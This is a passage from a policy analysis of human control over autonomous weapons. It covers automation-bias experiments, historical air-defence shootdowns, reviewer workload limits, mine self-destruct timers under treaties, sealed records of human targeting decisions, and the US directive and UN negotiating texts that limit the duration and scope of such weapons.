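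American law already contained a kind of stage requirement. According to Bode and Watts, it has barred missile defences such as Patriot from using lethal force without an "affirmative human decision" since 1987. Nobody defined the phrase, and Hawley thinks that in practice a person's mere presence at the control station was enough to satisfy it. After the shootdowns, new rules required crews to get specific permission from the Air Force before firing. Hawley says this took Patriot out of combat, because a ballistic missile arrives too quickly for crews to ask permission.

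### Following bad advice

Automation bias, or trusting a machine too much, takes two forms. People make errors of commission when they act on a machine's wrong advice, and errors of omission when they do nothing because the machine raised no alarm. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado made an error of commission.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) studied how readily people take advice on a similar task. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to judge from the shape of the wings and tail whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. Participants had 10 seconds for each picture, or 7 in the harder rounds. In most rounds an adviser then gave an opinion, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either a human analyst or an AI, and as either extensively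 tested or still being tested.

People changed their answers 23% of the time. When the adviser was an AI, the modelled rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. A moderate background seems to make people more willing to defer than a minimal one. People who did badly in the practice rounds also changed their answers more often.

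These figures don't measure how often people were misled, because some of the advice was right. Participants also identified just over half the aircraft correctly in practice rounds with no time limit, which is close to chance, and someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice. The harder rounds made people three or four percentage points more likely to switch, but these rounds both gave them less time and hid more of the aircraft, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of time pressure.

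In a later study, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to people closer to real operators, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 earlier participants who were 25 or younger and had been to university. In the easier rounds, where people could check the advice against the picture, cadets followed wrong AI advice an estimated 8% of the time and the comparison group 18%. Cadets also switched their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the comparison group hardly distinguished between the two.

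This is encouraging for anyone who wants to rely on trained people at the decide stage, but the cadets were in no danger and had only ten pictures to judge. They also committed to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas a Patriot crew sees the software's label first. I expect a tired crew under attack to accept more than 8% of wrong labels.

Kahn and colleagues also report the opposite error, which they call algorithm aversion. Both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, far more often than they followed wrong advice. That figure is doubtful, because the researchers say they kept only rounds in which the AI contradicted a person's first answer, but the analysis seems to include nearly every round with an AI adviser. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each, and an AI adviser in four of the nine conditions, there would be about 524 such rounds, and the analysis contains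 516. If so, it counts a cadet who was right from the start, and whose AI adviser agreed, as having rejected good advice. It would also make people look better at resisting wrong advice, because anyone who had already made the AI's mistake, and so had no reason to switch, would count as having resisted it.

People can become worse at checking software as it becomes more accurate. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people make more errors when checking an aid that is always highly accurate than one whose accuracy varies. After two hundred correct labels, checking the next one feels like a waste of time. If an army halves its software's error rate but its operators become twice as likely to miss an error, the number of wrong strikes stays the same.

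### Losing track of the situation

Operators also need situational awareness, the psychological term for noticing what is around them, understanding what it means, and anticipating what will happen next. Long periods of watching reduce this awareness. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer tick round a blank dial for two hours and press a key whenever it made a double jump. They missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter after that.

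People also need time to regain control when they take over from an automated system. In *Transition to manual* (Merat et al., 2014), drivers who took over from an automated car in a simulator needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. Steering is a different skill from judging a target, so a weapons rule should not copy that number, but it is long compared with the time many operators get. Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, says air defence operators often have only a couple of seconds to decide, after long stretches with nothing useful to do. Freedburg (2017) blames deaths involving Patriot missiles, Tesla cars and Airbus jets on the same difficulty of switching quickly from watching to controlling.

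One reason to prefer a rule that gives operators something to do is that the task makes them build up a picture of the scene. An operator has to do this to search the road and pick out a truck, but one who watches a munition for two hours in case it needs stopping may have no such picture when they have to decide. Hawley and his colleagues made a similar point about Patriot, that people with nothing reasonable to do in normal operation are unlikely to cope when they suddenly have to take over.

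### People also make mistakes without automation

Bode and Watts catalogued 28 air defence systems and studied several disasters in detail. They argue that automation has gradually left operators with a role that is both minimal and impossibly complex. Operators do little most of the time, but must know when to overrule software they may not understand. The pattern is plausible, but the study can't show how often operators prevented a disaster, because it examined cases that ended in one, and nobody holds an inquiry when a crew decides not to shoot at an airliner.

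Some of their cases also show people doing worse than the machine. In July 1988 the US Navy cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. The crew had about four minutes between the aircraft's appearance on radar and the decision to fire. They told the captain that it was descending, although the ship's Aegis combat system showed it climbing. Aegis caused part of the confusion because it had automatically changed the airliner's track number and reassigned the old one to a Navy jet landing elsewhere, and the captain didn't know about the change.

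Kahn and colleagues treat this as a case of people rejecting correct advice, and say that Aegis had identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner. Bode and Watts, citing the Pentagon's inquiry, say that Aegis couldn't determine aircraft types, so the crew had to. The inquiry is the better authority here. Aegis still had the correct altitude, which the crew got wrong. A nearby frigate, USS Sides, had the same radar data but no Aegis, and its captain held fire because the aircraft wasn't behaving like a warplane.

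In January 2020 an Iranian crew with a Tor-M1 missile system shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 over Tehran. The crew had received warnings of incoming cruise missiles, couldn't reach their superiors for permission, and had about ten seconds to interpret the radar. Bode and Watts think the system was probably in manual mode, because an airliner flies so differently from a cruise missile that the software wouldn't have misclassified it. If they are right, the system would not have fired on the airliner in automatic mode.

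The West Point cadets misidentified 23% of the aircraft in practice rounds, even with no time limit and nothing hidden. Removing the software would therefore still leave many mistakes and might add some.

One way to combine the operator's judgment with software is to let the software block a strike but never approve one. Suppose an operator misses one bad strike in five, and an automated check for civilian transponders, known clinics and the like misses half of those. One bad strike in ten then gets through. This works only if the operator and the check make different mistakes, which is less likely when the operator has already seen the software's label. The arrangement suits attacking trucks much better than defending a ship.

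### The 20-second claim

In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call reported that Israeli officers had approved some targets in Gaza in about 20 seconds each. The report relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The targets came from Lavender, software that rated how likely people in Gaza were to belong to an armed group. One of the officers said he mainly checked that the target was a man.

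The Israeli military denied the account, saying that Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence rather than a list of people to attack, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues also think early reports that operators had only seconds were probably incorrect, citing later reporting by The Washington Post. They think the real issue was how much uncertainty Israeli commanders accepted under their rules of engagement.

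The two explanations call for different remedies. If officers really had only 20 seconds, a minimum review time would help. If commanders had decided to accept weak evidence, an officer could study a file for an hour and still correctly approve the strike under the rules. Kahn and colleagues argue more generally that when people trust software too much because an army's procedures require it, the fault lies with the procedures and not with the operator's psychology. The Patriot crews are an example, because the Army had trained them to trust the system.

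Whether a given number of seconds is enough also depends on how closely the target was examined beforehand. Twenty seconds may be enough for someone who has followed a target all day to give final confirmation, but it is far too short if nobody looks at the target at any other time.

### How many approvals one person can give

The rate at which software proposes targets limits how long a reviewer can spend on each. If one reviewer receives 60 proposals an hour, they have at most one minute on average for each, and only if they never pause. If they spend 45 minutes of each hour reviewing, which is still demanding, the average falls to 45 seconds.

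The next table uses the same 45 minutes to show how many people an army would need.

| Time spent on each proposal | Most that one reviewer can handle per hour | Reviewers needed for 60 per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 135 | 1 |
| 1 minute | 45 | 2 |
| 5 minutes | 9 | 7 |
| 15 minutes | 3 | 20 |

These numbers are optimistic because they are based on proposals arriving at even intervals. If 60 an hour arrive at random, three or more will arrive in about one minute in twelve. The reviewer must then either rush or let a queue build up, and by the time the reviewer reaches the last proposal, the truck it targets may have driven into a village.

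Suppose 6 of the 60 proposals are wrong. If the reviewer follows wrong advice as often as the cadets did, the army makes about one wrong strike every two hours. If the reviewer follows it as often as the public did, the army makes about one an hour. Doubling the number of proposals would double the wrong strikes even if the reviewer stayed just as careful, which seems unlikely with half as much time for each proposal.

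Armies are buying this software largely to increase the number of targets each person can handle. Kahn and colleagues describe how 20 people in a US Army corps, using a targeting system called Maven, matched the performance of a cell that had needed more than 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war. If the output is the same, the human time behind each target has fallen by a factor of 100. Much of the lost time was probably spent on routine clerical work, but some of it gave people a chance to notice that something was wrong. Requiring human control at a particular stage does not by itself protect that time.

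A workload cap would reduce haste by limiting how many proposals the software may send to each reviewer. Proposals over the limit would wait or expire. An army could still attack more targets by training more reviewers, so the cap would do less to limit the use of force.

### What makes an approval substantive

Bode and Watts set three conditions for real control over a specific attack, in addition to the ability to abort it. Operators must understand how the system picks targets and where it tends to fail, know enough about the situation, and be able to scrutinise its choices instead of simply trusting them. The crew that fired on the Tornado had a minute and the authority to hold fire, but they met none of these three conditions very well.

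A minimum review time is the easiest practical safeguard to specify. For example, the software could lock the approve button for the first minute. This would prevent two-second approvals, but an operator could look at something else until the button unlocks. Even a longer review may not prevent a mistake, since the crew of the USS Vincennes had four minutes and still mistook an airliner for a fighter. The scene can also change during a longer review, so the operator still needs to check it again just before the strike.

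Independent information matters more than extra time, since looking longer at a red symbol will not correct a wrong label. Besides live video, a second sensor can help. Thales says the infrared camera on its Crotale air defence system lets operators see whether a dot on the radar is a dangerous aircraft or a toy drone. The order of information also matters. Operators could record their own judgement of the truck before the software reveals its label, as participants did in the aircraft experiments. A long explanation of the software's reasoning is less promising, since research that Kahn and colleagues cite suggests that mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

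An army can also test whether its reviewers are paying attention. Airport security systems insert images of weapons into the X-rays of real bags to see whether screeners notice. A targeting system could similarly insert proposals that are known to be wrong, as long as it can never carry them out. If reviewers approve most of these, their approval of a real proposal is weak evidence that it is correct.

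Finally, the operator needs to be able to refuse in practice. Refusing should take no more effort than approving, and commanders shouldn't punish operators for turning down targets that later prove to have been lawful. Otherwise operators will learn to approve targets when they are unsure.

A refusal must also remain in effect. Suppose each reviewer has an 80% chance of rejecting a particular bad strike, and the software sends every rejected proposal to another reviewer. After three reviewers, the chance that one of them has approved it is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, even though each had full power to refuse. To prevent this, the software should resubmit a rejected target only when there is new information about it, and should show the next reviewer why the last one rejected it.

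## Enforcing the limits: mine timers, software restrictions and records of human decisions

Treaties have set time limits on unattended weapons since 1907. Most of these limits apply to mines, and their history gives some idea of how to write such a rule and how well the mechanisms that enforce it work.

### Time limits in existing treaties

The oldest of these time limits is in Hague Convention VIII, which regulates naval mines that explode when a ship touches them. The text, reproduced by the US State Department's Office of the Historian, bans unanchored mines unless they become harmless within an hour after whoever laid them loses control of them. Nobody controls a drifting mine once it is in the water, so the hour starts more or less when the crew lays it. The same rule would be lenient for a munition with a radio link, because the hour would not start while the operator kept control.

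Two other rules in the same article depend on events instead of time limits. An anchored mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose, and a torpedo once it has missed. Similar rules would suit drones. A munition could lose its permission to attack when it leaves its assigned area, or when it loses track of the truck its operator chose, so that it doesn't select another target.

The convention has large gaps. It applies to a war only if every country fighting in it is a party, and countries without suitable mines only had to convert their stocks "as soon as possible". According to *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, a legal article on the treaty, the convention has never strictly applied in any war since. It also does not cover modern influence mines, which can detect a ship without touching it. The article concludes that the convention still influenced customary law on sea mines.

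*Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996* (1996) is far more exact about mines on land. It belongs to the CCW, the convention under which the UN talks on autonomous weapons also take place. The United Nations' status page for it, *Protocol II, as amended on 3 May 1996*, lists 106 parties. Its strictest timing rule covers anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter from a distance. No more than 10% may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine also needs a backup that deactivates it, such as a battery that runs out, and after 120 days no more than one mine in a thousand may still work.

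If an army scatters 10,000 of these mines, up to 1,000 may still be live after 30 days and up to 10 after 120 days. In that worst case, the backup can fail in at most 1% of the 1,000 mines still live after 30 days. A battery is a good backup because it tends to fail safely. If it dies early, the timer can't destroy the mine, but the mine can't detect anyone either.

The protocol sets different limits for other mines:

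| Weapon | When the clock starts | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Drifting contact mine (Hague VIII) | When the person who laid it loses control | 1 hour |
| Mine that fires fragments in one direction, unfenced but watched by nearby soldiers (Protocol II) | When soldiers start using it this way | 72 hours |
| Scattered anti-personnel mine (Protocol II) | When it lands | 30 days for self-destruction, 120 days for the backup |
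| Scattered anti-vehicle mine (Protocol II) | Not specified | No number; must have the mechanisms only "to the extent feasible" |

Governments could also postpone the 30-day and 120-day requirements by up to nine years for mines they already had. Belarus invoked this provision in a 2004 declaration, according to Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database. Governments never agreed on a firm time limit for anti-vehicle mines. A 2006 negotiating text in the library of UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists their "active life" among the most controversial issues in the talks.

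The protocol relies on annual reports, consultations between governments, and national laws that punish violators. Nobody inspects the mines, and outsiders know about the timers mainly from people who picked up mines that failed.

### How well the timers worked

The best-documented case is the 1991 Gulf War, which predates the protocol. GAO's *Military Operations* (2002), a report by the US Congress's audit office, examined the scatterable mines US forces used, which had timers of 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days. The US Department of Defense claimed that 99.99% of such mines destroy themselves. At that rate, about 12 of the roughly 118,000 mines used should have failed, but a contractor clearing one of seven sectors of the Kuwaiti battlefield reported finding 1,977 failed mines.

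That count is not fully reliable. It includes 746 anti-tank mines called RAAMs, although US forces reported firing only 432 in the war. Either the clearance teams misidentified some mines or the military's records are incomplete. The count of Gators, which made up nearly all the mines used, doesn't have this problem. The contractor found 1,046 of the 116,770 Gators used. Even if every other sector had none, that is 0.9%, about 90 times the claimed failure rate.

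DOD replied that the auditors had confused landmines with other unexploded ordnance and so exaggerated the failure rate. GAO answered that DOD had supplied no data to challenge the contractor's main finding. The 99.99% figure also conflicted with the Army's documents. According to a 1998 field manual, 2 to 5% of scatterable mines fail to self-destruct as intended, and a 2000 study reported a dud rate for RAAMs of over 7% with short timers and over 10% with long ones.

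A dud isn't always dangerous. Testers tried 564 mines from another system, Volcano, and 66 failed in some way. Of those, 24 had never armed and only one was a hazardous dud. The contractor's staff treated the Kuwaiti duds as live and thought they had seen Gators explode on their own more than a year after the war. They suspected that the desert heat had set the mines off, so their account doesn't prove that the mines could still detect a person or vehicle.

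The Pentagon had test results to support its claim. Over 14 years it had tested almost 67,000 mines at a proving ground, and none stayed live. This is strong evidence that fewer than one in 20,000 would stay live there, but much weaker evidence about mines that land on sand, hillsides or snow, where, Army manuals warn, they become less reliable.

The M85, a self-destructing Israeli submunition, had a similar history. Ynetnews reports that the manufacturer claimed a dud rate below 1%. The study *M85* (2007), by Norwegian People's Aid, examined the weapon's use in combat in Lebanon and put the rate at about 10%. The group, which clears mines and unexploded submunitions, re-released the study in September 2025 after Lithuania withdrew from the Convention on Cluster Munitions. In a new foreword, it argues that even a 1% rate would have left about 40,000 duds in southern Lebanon in 2006 because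 so many submunitions were used. A low failure rate would also produce many failures in a large enough drone swarm.

The study informed the 2008 negotiations on the convention, and Norwegian People's Aid notes that states did not exempt submunitions merely for having a self-destruct mechanism. *Definition of cluster munition and related terms* (2010), the British statute text reproducing the treaty's wording, requires a weapon to meet all five of its conditions to be exempt. The fifth condition, in addition to the four mentioned earlier, is that each submunition must weigh more than four kilograms.

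The treaty is an awkward model for limiting autonomous weapons because its exemption requires each submunition to detect its own target. A submunition that does this is an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition. Norwegian People's Aid lists sensor-fused weapons among its suggested alternatives to cluster munitions. The exemption was meant for weapons that avoid indiscriminate effects over an area, and a sensor is an improvement on scattering explosives blindly. The starting concern for a treaty on autonomous weapons would instead be that the sensor might pick the wrong target.

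The ICRC describes how many states eventually decided that restrictions and precautions on anti-personnel mines weren't enough and banned them completely. It draws on that history in proposing to ban autonomous weapons that target people, and to limit how long and over what area those that target objects can operate.

### Why a drone needs a shorter limit than a mine

A mine stays in one place and threatens the ground around it for as long as it works. The truck-hunting munition described earlier, flying at 150 km/h with a sensor covering a one-kilometre-wide strip, searches 25 square kilometres in ten minutes. If it had enough fuel for the 30 days that Protocol II allows a mine, it could search 108,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Bulgaria. It could search 150 square kilometres even within the Hague Convention's one-hour limit.

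An army can also mark a minefield, fence it and warn people to stay away. It can't easily do that along the route of a drone whose path depends on what it finds. The 1907 negotiators seem to have recognized that movement matters. They required drifting mines to become harmless within one hour, but asked states only to do their utmost to make anchored mines harmless within an unspecified "limited time".

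Mine timers mainly protect people who return after the fighting has moved on, while a drone's time limit exists because the commander's information goes out of date during the attack. This difference affects how much a faulty timer matters.

Suppose an army scatters 10,000 mines with four-hour timers, and 3% fail and stay live until their batteries run out after 120 days. The mines are live for a combined total of about 1,700 days while the timers run, and the 300 failures then add almost 36,000 days. With such a short timer, nearly all the danger comes from the mines that stay live after it runs out.

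Suppose the truck-hunting munition has fuel for six hours and a 20-minute timer that fails on 1% of flights. If the timer fails, the munition can hunt for another 340 minutes before its fuel runs out, but this adds an average of only 3.4 minutes per flight to the permitted 20. For a drone, choosing the right limit may therefore matter more than making the timer nearly perfect, although a fault that affected every munition at once would change that.

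A mine whose timer fails stays on the ground, where people can find and count it. But if a munition with a 20-minute limit hits a truck, the wreckage looks the same after 25 minutes as after 15, so it doesn't show whether the munition exceeded its limit.

### Building the limits into software

Just before the munition commits to a dive, a simple program could check that the munition will reach the target before the deadline, that the target is inside the permitted area, and that the munition has not used up its permitted attacks. The warhead would arm only if all three checks passed. If the program couldn't complete a check because a sensor had failed or two readings disagreed, it would treat that check as failed.

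US scatterable mines show how designers can make hardware err on the side of safety. According to GAO, a mine must receive two signals at launch before it can arm, usually a physical one such as spin and an electronic one that also starts the timer. It then tests its own circuits, and the roughly 0.5% of mines that fail destroy themselves immediately. The rest self-destruct after 80 to 100% of the set time, so a four-hour mine may explode after as little as 3 hours and 12 minutes. A munition over a village shouldn't blow itself up because of a bad circuit, but it could disarm its warhead instead.

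Keeping these checks on a separate circuit from the target-recognition software helps prevent a single fault from making the munition both mistake a civilian truck for a target and keep operating past its deadline. The time limit also has to hold after a restart. If the computer reboots in the 18th minute and starts counting from zero, the munition gains another 20 minutes, so a careful design would store the deadline itself or treat any restart as the end of the permission.

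If jamming blocks satellite positioning, the munition can estimate its position from its speed and direction, but the error grows. Properly designed software can allow for this by shrinking the permitted area as the error increases, so the area limit gradually becomes a time limit. Suppose the area measures 10 by 7.5 kilometres and the possible error grows by 100 metres a minute, a figure invented for the example. After 10 minutes the munition must stay a kilometre inside every edge, which leaves 44 of the original 75 square kilometres. After 30 minutes six square kilometres remain, and after 37.5 minutes none do.

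Limits on the number of attacks are easy to enforce on one munition but harder across a group. If a commander sends twelve single-use munitions and permits three strikes in total, the munitions have to signal one another when they strike. Jamming can block those signals, and all twelve might then attack. It is safer to divide the permission before launch, for example by enabling only three warheads and using the other munitions to search. This reduces the army's flexibility somewhat, since the munition nearest the target may not be enabled.

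Musandu (2014), an independent researcher in Nairobi, proposed similar software rules. A weapon would disarm or destroy itself if it could no longer move or if someone captured it. If its sensor data triggered conflicting rules, it would cancel the action and wait for new data. Musandu gives no test results for this design, but blocking an attack when the rules conflict is a sensible default.

### Why an inspector can't confirm a software limit

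A mine's timer is a physical part that inspectors can test. If they activate 29 randomly chosen mines and all of them destroy themselves on time, the inspectors can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 10%. To show with the same confidence that no more than one in a thousand still works after 120 days, they would need to test about 3,000 mines without a failure. This is expensive but possible, and the remaining mines will still have the same timers after the inspection.

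A munition's time limit may be a single number in its software, and someone can change it from 20 minutes to 2,000 without touching the airframe. The physicists Gubrud and Altmann (2013) warned more generally that turning a partially autonomous weapon into a fully autonomous one could be "as simple as throwing a (software) switch", and thought it virtually impossible to verify that no such switch exists. They wrote their paper, *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics who campaign for limits on military robots.

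In *Verification Is Possible*, Altmann (2024) added that access to the software wouldn't solve the problem. Armed forces would probably refuse to show it, and even if they agreed, they could upload a different version soon after the inspectors left. A ban on all armed drones would be easier to check, because bomb bays and weapon mounts are visible from outside. But about 40 countries already owned such drones, and Altmann did not expect those countries to give them up.

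Some newer proposals would put the check into the computer chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that states may want to prove to each other that their drones require a human in the loop. If a chip ran only approved software and could prove which version it was running, a later upload could be detected. Inspectors would still have to trust the chip and make sure it was the only computer able to fire the weapon. The small computers in the Russian drones at Zaporizhzhia cost a few hundred dollars each, so cost would not be a serious obstacle to adding another.

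### Sealing a record of each attack

Gubrud and Altmann propose checking attacks afterwards instead of weapons beforehand. Their treaty would require a human to select every target and start every attack, with narrow exceptions for defence against incoming projectiles. The state would keep evidence of these decisions in a form it couldn't later alter without detection.

Suppose an operator marks a truck at 14:31:05 and orders a drone to fire at 14:31:20. The control station saves the video and data the operator saw, a camera view of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes identifying the operator and the responsible commander. A device on the console then calculates a hash of this record and stores the hash with the time of the command. A hash is a short code that changes if even one bit of the record changes, and nobody can reconstruct the record from it. Gubrud and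 Altmann call the device a glass box because its hardware and software would be open for anyone to examine.

A second glass box on the drone detects the missile launch at 14:31:22 and stores that time with a hash of the drone's data. Right after the attack, the console sends its code to the drone, where the box stores it as evidence that the two were in contact. Inspectors from a treaty organisation periodically download the codes from both boxes, while the state keeps the video and all other data.

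Eight months later, villagers say that the truck was carrying farm workers and that no human chose it as a target. The organisation asks for the record and recalculates its hash. If the result matches the stored code, nobody has altered the record since the attack. The recorded time of the command must also be earlier than that of the launch, because a later command can't have caused the launch.

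The same record would provide evidence on both refinements of human control. The time between the last command and the strike shows whether the operator kept within a time limit. The video and commands show whether the operator marked that truck or only accepted the software's suggestion. Gubrud and Altmann suggest requiring one unmistakable action to select the target, at least where there is any ambiguity, and another to start the attack.

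Altmann would have the organisation check some attacks at random and investigate others that look suspicious, for example because a weapon reacted faster than a person could or a swarm would have needed an unrealistic number of operators. Random checks are better at detecting frequent violations than rare ones. If 5% of recorded attacks lacked a human decision, a random check of 50 attacks would have a 92% chance of including at least one of them. If only 1% did, the chance would fall to about 40%.

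### What the record can't prove

A matching hash proves that a record has not changed since the console sealed it, but not that the record was genuine to begin with. An army could feed a staged video into the system. Gubrud and Altmann accept that proving a command came from a particular person is difficult, and claim only that their evidence trail would be hard to forge. Altmann says researchers still need to study cheating systematically.

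A genuine record may also show somebody pressing a button two seconds after the target appeared, which satisfies a requirement for human approval at that stage without making the approval substantive. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), which deals with AI in general, argues that whistleblowers and interviews can test loosely defined commitments that many technical methods can't. For example, an operator could tell inspectors that officers punished anyone who refused targets, which a camera over the console would not record. Gubrud and Altmann also propose that national laws require soldiers to report violations.

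Limits are harder to enforce on weapons without a glass box, because random checks cover only recorded attacks. In 2013 Gubrud and Altmann expected that militarily powerful autonomous weapons would need extensive testing, which would be difficult to hide. This is probably still true of large systems, but it is less reassuring for small, cheap drones like those at Zaporizhzhia.

Drones that destroy themselves in the attack also destroy their glass box. For these, Altmann suggests sending the drone's data to the control station before impact and sealing both records there. But a Ukrainian drone often loses its link in the last few hundred metres, so the record of even a lawful attack may stop several seconds early. The station could seal a record as soon as the pilot locks on, which would at least prove that a person chose the target. If the link failed before lock-on, the army would have no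 such proof, and it would be hard to tell whether a claim of jamming was true.

A ship's gun in automatic mode has no human command for each shot, so the crew would need to record an earlier decision. *Meaningful Human Command* proposes an "advance control directive", modelled on the documents in which patients state what treatment they want if they can no longer decide. Commanders would work through possible situations in simulations, with fast events slowed down enough to follow, and then set out what the system may do. Investigators could later compare an incident with the directive. A console could seal the directive in the same way as a video, but it would only show what people had authorised in general, not that anyone had judged a particular target, so it would be a poor substitute where a person has time to look.

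### What states would refuse to disclose

Gubrud and Altmann assume that states would accept inspections and some data sharing only if the treaty strictly limited what these revealed. Live monitoring of a battle would be unacceptable because it could interfere with military operations and help the enemy. Attack video is also sensitive because it can show how well a sensor works at night and how the army found the target. Altmann therefore expects states to hand over records only when the information no longer matters to the fighting, perhaps after some months but probably not much more than a year.

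Protocol II contains a precedent for such a delay. An army must record the location of its minefields, the time it laid scattered mines and the setting of their self-destruct timers. Once active hostilities end, it must share what it knows about minefields it no longer controls, but it may withhold this information for security reasons while either side's troops remain on the other's territory.

A stolen database of codes would reveal more than the "strings of gibberish" Gubrud and Altmann describe, because the times stored with the hashes would be readable. A list of times from each console would show how many attacks a unit carried out and when it was busiest. The army could avoid this by including the times in the hash instead of storing them in readable form, but then the inspectors couldn't compare them without asking for the record.

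Recent work on nuclear weapons suggests a way to check records of human decisions without disclosing them. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) describes a "passport" for each warhead, in which the owner seals an entry whenever it moves, services or dismantles the warhead. The owner then demonstrates that each entry complies with the treaty by using zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing the data. An army could in principle use the same method to prove that every recorded strike came within 20 minutes of a human decision, without disclosing when any of the strikes happened. The proof would be reliable only if the records were accurate.

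Some records would be embarrassing as well as secret. A video that proves a human chose the target also identifies the person responsible if the strike was a war crime. Governments would therefore be most tempted to withhold the records that outsiders most want to see. The treaty could treat refusing to release a record as a violation in itself, but that wouldn't establish what happened in the strike.

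Altmann thinks cost and technology are minor obstacles and the main problem is political will. States don't always insist on verification before accepting a ban. Gubrud and Altmann point out that the bans on expanding bullets and blinding lasers have no compliance measures, yet states regularly respect them. Those weapons offer a smaller military advantage than autonomous ones might, so the comparison is only partly encouraging. Armies already routinely record their remote-controlled attacks, and Altmann suggests they could start sealing those records before any treaty exists, with a trusted intermediary holding the codes.

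## What governments and the UN talks have accepted

The US Department of Defense has applied a kind of time limit to autonomous weapons since 2012 through Directive 3000.09, which also contains the most cited definition of these weapons. The directive doesn't set a number of minutes or reserve any stage of an attack for a person. The drafts that governments have debated at the UN talks mostly take the same approach, naming what a state should limit and leaving the state to decide how strictly.

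### The American directive

Under the 2012 version, a weapon must complete its engagements in a timeframe consistent with what its commander and operator intend. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get more input from the operator before continuing. The Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023 and extended this clause to the geographic area and other operational constraints. (A later revision could change the wording again.)

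If the commander intends the truck hunt to last 20 minutes, the munition must stop when the time is up unless an operator gives it more. If a jammer has cut the link, the operator can't do that, so the munition has to stop. But if the commander intends the hunt to last two days, the munition may hunt for two days. The clause guards against a weapon doing something its commander didn't intend, but it doesn't limit what the commander may intend.

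The clause's effect also depends heavily on what "engagement" covers. If an engagement begins only when the munition locks on to a truck, the clause doesn't limit the search. The clause's purpose favours counting the whole search as part of the engagement, since a commander who plans for 20 minutes doesn't expect a strike the next morning.

The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American officials told the UN talks in 2018 that the right level can differ between weapons, between kinds of warfare, and even between the functions of one weapon. This is reasonable up to a point, because a sailor guarding a ship and a pilot over a market don't need to do the same things. But a commander exercises judgment over the use of force just by deciding to launch, and the department itself decides whether that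 was enough.

The directive's firmest requirement is that senior officials review most autonomous weapons before development starts and again before the armed forces field them. Weapons that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks are exempt if an operator supervises them and they target objects and not people. The truck-hunting munition and almost any other weapon that roams would need the review, although the deputy secretary of defense can waive it if the military need is urgent.

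The directive also classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if it is meant to engage only "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The GGE's exclusion for a "specific group of targets" is very similar. If the commander sends the munition after the six trucks from the barracks, it probably falls outside both the directive's senior review and the GGE's agreed characterisation.

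### Duration in the UN texts

In its 2023 report, the GGE agreed that states should limit the duration and scope of these weapons' operations and the types of target, and must train operators adequately, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The group decides by consensus, so Russia and the United States, which both resist a treaty, did not block this.

The chair then spent two and a half years on a working draft, revising it after each round of talks. The version of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), says that context-appropriate human judgement and control "is needed" to ensure that the weapons comply with international law. It then lists five measures by which states "should ensure" this control.

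Under the draft's second measure, the people responsible for using a weapon should be able to anticipate and control its effects, "including by limiting or otherwise restricting the scale of the operation". Scale includes the duration, the types of targets, the geographical scope, and the number of engagements the weapon can undertake by itself. These are nearly all the limits the ICRC asks for, but the draft gives no value for any of them.

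A state that gave the truck-hunting munition a six-hour limit would therefore have limited its duration. A critic could still object that nobody can anticipate the effects of six hours over a busy road. The critic would have the stronger argument, because the draft ties the limit to anticipating effects, but the state using the munition would itself decide whether the objection is correct.

Another paragraph of the December draft is more forceful and contains no "should". It prohibits the use of LAWS "if their effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited", as IHL requires in the circumstances. This could work as an indirect time limit, since a long enough flight over changing ground makes the effects unforeseeable. Governments that think existing law is sufficient could still accept it fairly comfortably, because it bans only what they believe the law already bans.

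Whether a time limit would hold in practice depends on two of the other measures. Under the third, the system can't significantly change its own mission parameters without a human, including by learning during the mission. Otherwise, a munition could extend its own deadline. Under the fourth, states should ensure that a weapon can be deactivated in time "and/or" that it carries a mechanism to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. Because of the "or", a munition with a radio link and no timer would comply, but if the link were jammed, it would keep searching for targets until it ran out of fuel. The American directive is stricter on this point because it requires a weapon that can't reach its operator to stop once the intended time is up.

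### What survived the last week

In July 2026 the chair circulated the elements as a draft report. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC urged delegates to keep the four measures then attached to the paragraph on human control, and warned that their level of detail "must not be lost". It also complained that the draft had dropped a restriction on which objects the weapons may attack.

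On 3 September, with a day and a half left, the chair presented a revision. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, he had split one of the measures in two because some delegations thought its opening words contained its main point. He described another as "in essence, in line with the language of the 2023 report", with some clarification to make it operational. This was probably the measure on duration, since the 2023 report addressed the subject only through limits on targets, duration and scope. According to another United Nations transcript, India's delegate said the same afternoon that the paragraphs on the human role were in good shape, but that the practical measures needed more discussion because the group had given them less attention.

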